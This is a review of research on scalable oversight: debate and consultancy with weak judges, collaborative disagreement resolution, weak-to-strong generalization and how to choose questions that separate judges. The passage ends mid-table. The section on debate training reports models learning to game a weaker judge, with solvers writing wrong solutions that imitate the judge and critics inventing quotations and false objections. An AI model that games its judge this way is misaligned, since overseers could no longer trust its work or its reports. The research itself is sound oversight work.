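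Debate changed the gaps between judges in ways that could mislead a developer. It narrowed the gap between GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, partly because GPT-3.5 improved and partly because Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse. It widened the gap between GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, which also got worse.

Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time can make a judge less accurate than the judge would be with no help, so a procedure can beat consultancy without improving on the judge's unaided accuracy.

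Comparing open consultancy with open debate, in which the model chooses its own side, was more useful. Judges usually accepted a wrong answer when a consultant chose it, but they noticed the error far more often when the first debater chose it and an opponent argued against it. Judges also rejected more right answers in open debate.

The balance between these effects depends on how often the model picks the right answer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on 84% of the text questions without an article. At that rate, a judge who loses one percentage point of accuracy when the model is right has to gain more than five when it is wrong to keep the same overall accuracy. This helps explain why open debate could catch many more mistakes without raising overall accuracy on these questions.

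Three rounds of debate were no better than one, and asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict usually had no effect or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. Stronger debaters raised the judge's accuracy on questions about an article the judge couldn't see, but hardly at all on other questions, where the judge depended on them less.

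### When a critic is a better judge than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition, open consultancy, has no critic.

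The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out a rule and produce the right grid. They scored judges by macro-F1, which a judge cannot raise much by accepting every answer.

| Task | Solver and critic (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain over consultancy in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |
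| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |

The two figures for Qwen3.5-122B differ because a simpler prompt improved the judge's score under consultancy but hardly changed its score under debate. The researchers consider 7.3 the safer estimate. They did not try the simpler prompt on the logic puzzles, so the gains there could also depend on the prompt's wording.

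In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A critic could name an input on which a program failed, or an example grid that didn't fit the proposed rule. Consultancy had made judges more willing to accept solutions in general.

The difference in solving ability between the paired models did not predict which pairings gained from debate. Debate did not help when Qwen3.5-35B was paired with Qwen3-4B, even though the larger model solved 13 percentage points more of the programming problems, but it did help when Qwen3.5-122B was paired with Qwen3.5-35B, where the larger model solved only 8.5 points more.

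Elasky and colleagues found a better predictor of success by comparing how well the critic and the judge could each tell whether a solution was correct. In the three successful pairings, the critic did this better than the judge did without a critic. In the other two, their scores were almost the same. The critic gpt-oss-120B scored slightly below its judge, and the critic Qwen3.5-35B scored only 0.7 points above its judge. Debate therefore had almost no gap to close in those pairings.

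Where there was a gap, reading the critique closed nearly all of it. Judges who had read the critique scored within 3 points of the critic. None of them did much better than the critic, which suggests a limit to how much critiques can help. The critics' mistakes were mostly failures to object to a wrong solution, and a judge who depends on the critic will miss those errors too.

The second proposed condition is that the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In transcripts where the judge had reached the right verdict, the researchers recorded how often it had worked through the problem itself. The three judges that benefited did this 78% to 100% of the time, with or without a critic. With a critic, the rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61–67% to 25–53% for Qwen3-4B.

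Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in two, so the experiment cannot show whether each is necessary. A judge who adopted a better critic's opinion without checking it would also score higher. Checking matters more when the critic may be wrong or dishonest. Pairing a clearly better critic with a judge who only summarises would show whether the second condition matters by itself.

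One critique was enough, since adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings and had no measurable effect on the scores. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant, who independently produced a solution and argued for it, did not match the gain from debate. The useful addition was therefore an independent check, and a developer who needs a verdict on one answer can skip the later rounds.

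The researchers stress that five pairings is a small sample. Ranking them on an irrelevant property would still have a one-in-ten chance of putting the two failures last. The successful pairings also contained the most capable models, and two of the three used logic puzzles while both failures used code, so several explanations could fit the pattern.

The researchers have since offered another explanation. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they rewrote in June 2026 and extended with a set of mathematics problems, they write that debate helps when the judge is above a threshold of capability. If the critic's advantage matters instead, a developer could keep gpt-oss-20B as the judge and find a better critic. If the judge is below the threshold, a better critic will not help, so the developer needs a better judge. Pairing gpt-oss-20B with a much stronger critic would help decide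 between the two explanations.

### Experts who settle the question themselves

Another approach gives the judge less to do. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. Each model looks for the exact point on which they disagree, known as the crux, and may adopt the other's answer instead of defending its own to the end. The judge then reads the exchange, which lasts at most five turns.

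Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, judged 620 cases from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), three sets of expert-level questions. The judges averaged 19.6% alone, 49.2% after debates, 57.0% after reading two separate consultants, and 62.1% after disagreement resolution.

Since one of the two answers was always right, choosing between them at random would score 50%. The debates therefore narrowed the judges' options to two answers but, on average, did not help them choose between those two. Always following the stronger of the two consultants would have scored 64.6%, more than disagreement resolution achieved.

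The procedure also nearly removed the differences between the two judges.

| Experts and questions | Debate: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma (difference) | Resolution: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma (difference) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, GPQA | 63.9, 50.0 (13.9) | 67.5, 65.9 (1.6) |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, SuperGPQA | 68.3, 52.0 (16.3) | 64.7, 64.7 (0) |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, HLE | 34.7, 44.3 (−9.6) | 38.6, 37.5 (1.1) |
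| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, GPQA | 69.2, 46.8 (22.4) | 77.2, 74.3 (2.9) |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, SuperGPQA | 41.7, 46.2 (−4.5) | 66.2, 66.7 (−0.5) |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, HLE | 32.6, 41.3 (−8.7) | 58.8, 62.5 (−3.7) |

A simplified version of a formula in the paper explains this. If the judge always accepts an answer on which the experts agree, then

judge's accuracy = A + D × q

where A is the share of cases in which both experts settle on the right answer, D is the share in which they still disagree at the end, and q is the judge's chance of choosing the right side of a disagreement. In a debate nobody may change sides, so A is 0, D is 1, and accuracy is simply q. With disagreement resolution, the experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, so D was 0.04 or less. If one judge has a q of 0.7 and another has 0.5, the gap between them is 20 points after debates and at most 0.8 points after disagreement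 resolution. The slightly larger differences in the table amount to three questions at most.

The same formula shows why a strong judge can do worse with disagreement resolution than with debate. If the experts settle on the right answer 56% of the time and never remain in disagreement, a judge whose q is above 0.56 will do better with debate. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern when they added GPT-4 as a third judge for the cases that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 argued. Disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judge but trailed debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the stronger ones. They ranked the judges by how well each answered the questions alone, but this ranking is not very firm. On GPQA, for instance, the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B differed by only two questions.

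Both judges can perform poorly even when the gap between them is small. GPT-4o-mini rejected the experts' agreed answer in only 2 of 607 cases. On HLE, GPT-4o and Claude often agreed on the wrong answer, and both judges scored below 40%, although Claude's first answers alone would have scored 63.6%. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow their instructions honestly. If dishonest experts agreed on a false answer, these judges would almost certainly accept it. The procedure therefore makes good use of honest experts but provides very little oversight.

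### Judges who already hold an opinion

Judges often have a view before they hear any arguments. Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Such a belief makes related false statements more convincing.

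The 507 judgments cover five conditions. In the main debate condition, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. The percentages in the debate condition imply 92 participants, so the 95% interval for final accuracy is about 47% to 68%. The debates corrected more people than they misled, but the judges' final accuracy may still have been no better than chance.

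Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When the researchers grouped participants and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. The gain from voting suggests that the participants' mistakes were partly independent.

The model judges started much higher and moved in both directions.

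| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. Debate widened the gap between those two judges from about 13 points to 43. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same score before debate but were 11 points apart after it. How much these models already knew was therefore a poor guide to how well they could judge a debate.

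### Whether the models had a gap left to close

Carro and colleagues suggest that the models did not improve much because they had already learned most of the facts in training. A judge starting at 85% can gain at most 15 points. In the hidden-story experiments, judges could not have learned the answers beforehand and started near 50%.

This explains some of the results. Debate improved Gemini 3 Flash's score by only 3 points, which a test with about 200 debates could easily miss, but that eliminated more than two-fifths of its errors. Debate eliminated 37% of GPT-5.2's errors and 28% of the human participants' errors, so relative to how much each could improve, it helped GPT-5.2 at least as much as it helped people.

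High starting scores cannot explain why some judges got worse. Gemma 3 4B could have gained 28 points but lost 25. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters. On this view, Gemma 3 4B was too weak to assess the arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4 was too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But debate did help the human judges, who presumably had the largest disadvantage, so people and small models may be weak in different ways.

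The researchers also lowered the models' accuracy before the debate to about 50% by instructing half of the judges to hold a false general belief and the other half a true one. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, while the other three large models changed little. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief got worse, from 13.1% to 8.1%.

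Extra room therefore helped some judges, but the experiment may not simulate ignorance well. A model instructed to believe something false still has the information and skill that a debate is meant to supply, so its verdicts may just reflect how strictly it follows the instruction.

### When belief matters less than the procedure

Judges' real beliefs provide a better test. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether particular claims were true, both before and after hearing from GPT-4o models that could cite sources. They could also ask questions, and they completed 448 debate and 448 consultancy sessions.

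| Participants | Debate: before, after | Consultancy: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Debate improved the scores of both mainstream and sceptical participants by 7 points, so the gap of about 2 points between the groups stayed the same. With consultancy, the mainstream group went from 4 points ahead of the sceptical group to 8 points behind. Mainstream participants' final scores were 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but about half of that difference arose because consultancy lowered their scores. Sceptical participants' final scores were 4.7 points higher with debate, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

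People with mainstream views started with only a small advantage, because a person can hold a sound general belief and still get details wrong. For example, someone who believes that masks work may reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones.

The mainstream group did badly with consultants mainly because wrong consultants talked them out of right answers. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, only 39.5% of mainstream participants kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptical ones. The groups were much closer when a consultant argued against a wrong answer, with 77.5% of mainstream participants and 72.1% of sceptical ones changing their minds. The consultancy gap therefore had more to do with how easily each group gave in to confident false arguments than with what each group knew.

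The 68 people each judged several claims, so the results are less certain than those from 896 independent sessions would be. Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges. A model without special instructions scored 69.8% after debates, about the same as people, while models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5%. But in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, giving models a belief to hold made most of them far less accurate, so instructions about belief are evidently an unreliable way to create either a strong or a weak judge.

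Neither study had human experts judge the same claims. The answer key came from published evidence in one study and from the researchers in the other. We therefore know that debate improved non-experts' judgments, but not how far they still fell short of experts' judgments.

### Debaters who train against a weaker judge

In nearly all of these experiments, the debaters had never practised against the judge. If developers use debate for training, the debaters will get many chances to learn what persuades the judge. Earlier attempts at such training had not significantly improved judges' accuracy, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an improvement.

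Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker, fixed judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, partly by inserting comments that imitated the judge. Training a critic alongside the model kept the judge reliable for longer and made the model slightly better at mathematics.

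The researchers then weakened the judge by limiting how much it could reason. An extra round in which the solver answered the critic helped this weaker judge, and the model it trained became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. The weaker judge's verdicts were still less accurate than the normal judge's, so the extra round narrowed the gap between the trained models more than the gap between the judges.

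Extra rounds had made no difference in experiments by Elasky and colleagues or in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues. Training may explain why the results differ. Critics trained against the weakened judge learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. A rebuttal is clearly useful against such a critic, but much less useful against one that points out a real error.

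The critic could also exploit the normal judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The researchers limited it to 150 words, which kept the contest balanced but left less space to explain a subtle mistake. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver improved but the critic learned to win with false objections. They suggest those results differed partly because the model could already solve most of the problems and the judge could already assess them.

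Tests with untrained debaters can underestimate the gap between judges, because a weak judge may match a strong one at first and then fall behind as the debaters learn which false arguments it accepts. A developer who relies on the weak judge would need to compare it with the strong one again during training, using the current debaters' arguments.

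## Training strong models on weak judges' labels

A judge whose single verdicts are unreliable may still be good enough to train a model. When a developer uses one verdict to decide whether to release an answer, a wrong verdict releases a bad answer or blocks a good one. But a model trained on thousands of verdicts learns patterns that fit most of them, so scattered mistakes can cancel out, as they can when a noisy judge votes many times on one question. The model can then become more accurate than the judge that labeled its training data, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization.

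### How the experiment works

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. For each task, the researchers took these steps:

1. They split the labeled data in half and fine-tuned a small model on one half with the correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
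2. The weak supervisor labeled the other half. On most tasks its labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct.
3. They fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.
5. They scored all three models against correct labels on separate test questions.

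The weak supervisor serves as the weak judge and the ceiling model as the strong judge, so the difference between their scores is a judge gap. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of that gap that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 100% means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

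Burns and colleagues used 22 public language datasets, which they turned into yes-or-no questions. They also used chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best first move, and reward modeling, in which it had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a person preferred.

| Task | PGR | As the student grew |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rose |
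| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Fell |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Stayed roughly constant |

Different remedies helped on different tasks. On the language tasks, the researchers added a term to the training objective that reinforced the student's confident predictions, even where they contradicted the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, it worked better to train in small steps, with each model labeling data for a slightly larger one. This method helped little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

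### What PGR can hide

PGR is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor's and the ceiling's scores is small. PGR is 50% both when the supervisor, student and ceiling score 70%, 71% and 72% and when they score 60%, 75% and 90%. A one-point error in the student's score could put the first PGR anywhere from 0 to 100%, but the second only between 47% and 53%. With 1,000 test questions, a score of 71% has a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

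*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from reward models trained on public preference data. On one safety dataset, the supervisor scored 87.97% and the ceiling model 88.05%. The test set had 1,222 comparisons, so the gap was one comparison. A student that scored 89.20% therefore had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 1,537.5%.

Summing the gains and the gaps before dividing gives a more stable figure. Across Le and colleagues' 12 combinations of dataset and model family, PGR for students trained in the ordinary way ranged from −89% to about 1,000%. These students' gains over their supervisors totaled 14.4 points and the gaps totaled 26.5 points, so the pooled PGR was 54%.

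A lower PGR can also belong to a better student. In an image experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two stronger models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. The other reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 42%. (Neither student had seen any labels in its original training, so these gains did not depend on having met similar labeled examples before.)

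PGR also counts what the student could do before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) therefore measures recovery starting from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's. The table compares the two measures for one of the paper's students, which answered multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. Its supervisor scored 43.1%.

| Student's training | Score | PGR | Recovery from untrained score |
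|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 81% | 0% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 83% | 12% |
| Weak labels chosen by a filter | 80.9% | 99% | 96% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

Random weak labels improved this student by less than a point, even though its PGR was 83%. Burns and colleagues saw a similar problem in chess, where some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Researchers who report PGR should therefore also report the three scores used to calculate it and the student's score before training.

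### Random and systematic mistakes

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can train students whose accuracy differs widely. Suppose each supervisor gives 10,000 labels, of which 3,000 are wrong. The first makes its mistakes at random, so about 70% of its labels are right for every kind of question, and a student that learns the majority pattern can approach 100% accuracy. The second is wrong about every long answer and right about everything else, so its student learns to misjudge long answers and reaches only 70% accuracy. More labels improve the first student but only make the second more confident in its errors.

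Whether a student outperforms its supervisor depends on whether it can predict when the supervisor will be wrong. Burns and colleagues tested this with science questions and very simple models. The student could use the whole list of numbers that a language model computes internally for each question, while each supervisor could use only the first part of the list, so the student could copy any supervisor exactly. When trained on a supervisor's labels, the student did hardly any better than that supervisor.

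The researchers then took correct labels and flipped some at random, so that the labels were as accurate as before. The student did much better than these labels. Finally, they added random errors to the labels of one copyable supervisor. The student came close to the supervisor's original accuracy, so training had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

The same thing happened with full language models. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with equal error rates but errors on different questions, and PGR varied widely between sets. When the errors were on the longest questions, students learned them quickly. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. In the most extreme test, every question included a sentence stating the supervisor's verdict, so students could easily copy it. Average PGR fell from around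 20% to 0.2%, or from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence term.

In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this encouraging result may not last. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to imitate, whereas a model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes. People could then be worse supervisors than a small model of equal accuracy.

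### Why a student can correct its supervisor

Real supervisors tend to fail on particular kinds of question rather than at random. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a student can sometimes correct such failures too. In the paper's model, each example contains easy signals, hard signals or both, and the supervisor can use only the easy ones.

Suppose a supervisor sorts 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs. It recognizes faces but not tails.

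| What the photograph shows | Number | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Face and tail | 600 | 600 |
| Face only | 300 | 300 |
| Tail only | 100 | 50, by guessing |

The supervisor is 95% accurate. Tails appear in 700 photographs, and 650 of those (93%) have correct labels, because the supervisor could see a face in most of them. A student that can recognize tails can learn from these labels which tails belong to dogs, and then sort the tail-only photographs that the supervisor had to guess on. If 100 photographs showed both a face and a tail and 600 showed only a tail, 57% of the labels on tails would be correct, and the student would have much less to learn from.

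The proof applies only when the supervisor is a linear model and the student is a small two-layer network. Easy signals must also be stronger or more common than hard ones, examples with both must far outnumber those with only hard signals, and the student must have plenty of data. Under these conditions, the student reaches almost zero error on new examples while its predictions still differ from some of its training labels. In the researchers' experiments, students that kept training until they fitted every label fell back to about the supervisor's accuracy.

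Burns and colleagues had also found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often peaked and then dropped during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks and 5 in reward modeling, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

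A student model is unlikely to correct a supervisor's mistake that it would have made itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how similar supervisors and students were before training, using a score that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The study trained 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion.

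Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, since a student that starts far behind its supervisor both disagrees with it more and has more to learn. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still unlikely to be due to chance but explains only about an eighth of the remaining variation. They point out that these are correlations, and that nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

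The average scores show what students took from their supervisors.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Same model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The supervisors were smaller, but fine-tuning had made them better at these tasks than the untrained students. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it often used what it already knew instead of copying the supervisor's error. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that the student had learned things from the supervisor that training on correct labels did not bring out. Some of that 42.2% could be luck, because two training runs of one model rarely fail on exactly the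 same questions.

A student that combined all the knowledge in both models would reach an estimated 89.2%. The "ceiling" in PGR is therefore not a true maximum, and PGR can exceed 100% even when the judge gap is large enough to measure well.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. If this trend continues, replacing a weak supervisor with a stronger one may help less than the stronger one's accuracy suggests, because the student will share more of its remaining errors.

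### Choosing which weak labels to use

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. PGR was positive on 21 of 25 datasets. On the other four, all three models were nearly perfect, so there was no gap to recover.

The group then tried to improve the results, mostly without success. Training with the confidence term beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which could be chance (p = 0.135 or 0.079, depending on the test). Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit from it at these model sizes. The group also trained a simple classifier on the student's internal activations and dropped the 10% of labels that disagreed with it most. Students trained on the remaining labels did worse than those trained on all of them.

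Uzunoğlu and colleagues had much more success with a different filter. They trained a small network, which they call a trust function, to estimate the probability that the weak supervisor's answer is correct, based on the supervisor's internal activations. After training it on a benchmark with known answers, they used it to score the supervisor's labels on other benchmarks and trained the student only on the highest-scoring labels.

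One supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, answered 52.6% of general-knowledge questions correctly, but 98% of the labels the filter kept were correct. Students trained on the filtered labels did about as well as students trained on the same number of correct labels in five of eight supervisor-student pairs, significantly better in one and significantly worse in two. Filtering by the supervisor's own confidence was less effective.

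The two filters probably differ so much because they learned from different information. EleutherAI's classifier learned from the weak labels, so it could detect labels that broke the supervisor's usual pattern but not mistakes that fit the pattern. The trust function's training included correct answers, so it could learn when this supervisor tends to be wrong.

In chess, some students did better after training on filtered labels than on correct ones. Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on filtered labels and 39.9% after training on correct labels for other puzzles. When it trained on the filtered puzzles with correct moves in place of the supervisor's, it solved 43.6%, so the advantage came mostly from the choice of puzzles. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but this does not fully explain the advantage, because a random sample of equally easy puzzles helped only the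 smaller students.

A weak judge's verdicts can thus be good training data if someone can tell which ones to keep. Selecting them still requires some trustworthy labels from a similar task, and the trust function worked less well when the task's format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. EleutherAI also concludes that developers need reliable labels, because even when a student generalizes well, someone has to verify it.

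### Reward models on new kinds of data

In most of these experiments, the test questions resembled the training questions. Le and colleagues trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others about the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The datasets differ in their prompts, raters and response style. For example, the average preferred response is 389 tokens (pieces of words) long in HelpSteer3 but 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

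The researchers also tried a method they call representation anchoring. It penalizes the student during training if its internal activations for a response move far from those of the original pretrained model. The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic helpfulness | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
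| Student, ordinary training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, anchored | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Strong model, correct labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The ordinary student looks acceptable on HelpSteer3 but scores close to chance on Anthropic's data. Weak labels are only part of the reason, since the strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels also scored only 61.0% on Anthropic's data, compared with 72.6% for a strong model trained on that data.

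Averaged over all the transfers to a new dataset, ordinary students scored 6.4 points below a strong model trained on that dataset's correct labels. A student trained on correct labels from the original dataset would still have scored 5.2 points below, so the weak labels accounted for only 1.2 points. Anchoring reduced the 1.2 points to 0.2 but did not reduce the other 5.2. For a reward model used on new kinds of request, the choice of training data therefore mattered more in these tests than the strength of the judge who labeled it.

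Anchoring did not always help. Among Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, the weak supervisor scored 59.4% on Anthropic's data, the anchored student 56.8%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 58.4%. The judge gap was slightly negative here, so there was no advantage over the weak supervisor for the student to recover.

### Why reward modeling went badly in 2023

Burns and colleagues left open why PGR was so much lower in reward modeling than on the language tasks. Noise may be one reason, since people often disagree about which response is better. But random errors in the test labels shrink the top and bottom of the PGR fraction by the same factor, so they make PGR less certain without lowering it on average. Noise in the training labels could matter more, but it would affect both the ceiling model and the supervisor. Neither Burns and colleagues nor Le and colleagues compared cleaner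 preference labels with noisier ones, so this explanation remains largely untested.

A low ceiling is another possible explanation. If a model trained on correct labels is hardly better than the weak supervisor, the gap is small and PGR is erratic. This fits the results of Le and colleagues, whose PGRs were sometimes far above 100% and sometimes far below zero. It does not fit the results of Burns and colleagues, whose PGRs stayed near 10% across many pairs of models, because an unstable ratio should have varied more.

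The third explanation is that the student lacks a usable internal representation of what makes a response good, so it has little relevant knowledge for weak labels to draw on. Burns and colleagues tested this by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without telling it which responses people preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, it brought PGR to 30% to 40%, similar to the other tasks. One weakness of the test is that people or stronger models had written some of the responses, so the student may have learned from their quality.

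Le and colleagues found evidence that training on weak labels can also damage representations the student already has. They froze the trained reward models and fitted a simple classifier to their internal activations, using correct HelpSteer3 labels. The classifier scored 71.1% with the ordinary student's activations and 75.2% with the anchored student's. Le and colleagues do not claim that this damage is the only cause of poor transfer.

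Missing representations are the best supported of the three explanations. They would also help explain why ordinary students recovered 54% of the pooled gap in the newer study. Those students had already learned to hold conversations, while Burns and colleagues started from models trained only to predict text. But the two studies also used different data and model sizes. Giving the same weak preference labels to one model before and after its conversational training would show how much that training matters.

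## Choosing questions that separate judges

An experiment on closing the gap between a weak judge and a strong one needs questions on which the two differ. On one of Le and colleagues' safety datasets the two were almost level, so no result there could tell a good training method from a bad one. A researcher can check for this beforehand with a trial in six steps:

1. Decide which judge is stronger from evidence outside the question set.
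2. Have people check the labels without seeing either judge's verdicts.
3. Score a guesser that knows only the base rate, for instance one that accepts every answer.
4. Sort the questions by difficulty and look for groups where both judges score near the maximum, or no better than the guesser.
5. Give both judges the same questions and count those that only one of them gets right.
6. Repeat the comparison on fresh questions.

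### A trial with 400 questions

Suppose two judges mark each of 400 AI-written answers right or wrong, and earlier exams have shown that one judge knows the subject better.

| | Weak judge right | Weak judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judge right | 260 | 45 |
| Strong judge wrong | 15 | 80 |

The strong judge answered 305 of the 400 questions correctly (76.25%) and the weak judge 275 (68.75%), a gap of 7.5 points. Both were right or both were wrong on 340 questions, so the whole gap comes from the other 60, of which the strong judge got 45 right and the weak judge 15.

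McNemar's test asks whether luck could explain a split of 45 to 15. If the judges were equally good, each of the 60 questions would be like a coin toss. The difference between the two counts would then average zero, with a variance of 60. The test divides the squared difference by that variance:

(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 900 / 60 = 15

Luck alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 15 or more about once in 9,000 trials. The 95% interval for the gap is 3.8 to 11.2 points. If the judges had earned these scores on separate sets of 400 questions each, the interval would widen to 1.3 to 13.7 points, because one judge might have drawn easier questions.

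The test assumes that the questions are independent. If the 400 answers were eight attempts at each of 50 problems, one misunderstood problem could account for several of the 45 wins. The researcher would then have to treat the 50 problems as the units of analysis.

A guesser that accepts every answer scores 50% if half of the answers are correct, and both judges beat it comfortably. If 280 of the 400 answers were correct, the guesser would score 70% and beat the weak judge. In that case, the researcher should compare the judges' true positive and true negative rates before relying on a gap in accuracy.

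The researcher can look for floors and ceilings by rating each question's difficulty according to how many other judges get it wrong. Suppose half of the answers in each group are correct and the results are as follows.

| Questions | Number | Strong judge | Weak judge | Only strong right | Only weak right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 140 | 94% | 93% | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Middling | 140 | 79% | 60% | 30 | 4 | 18.6 |
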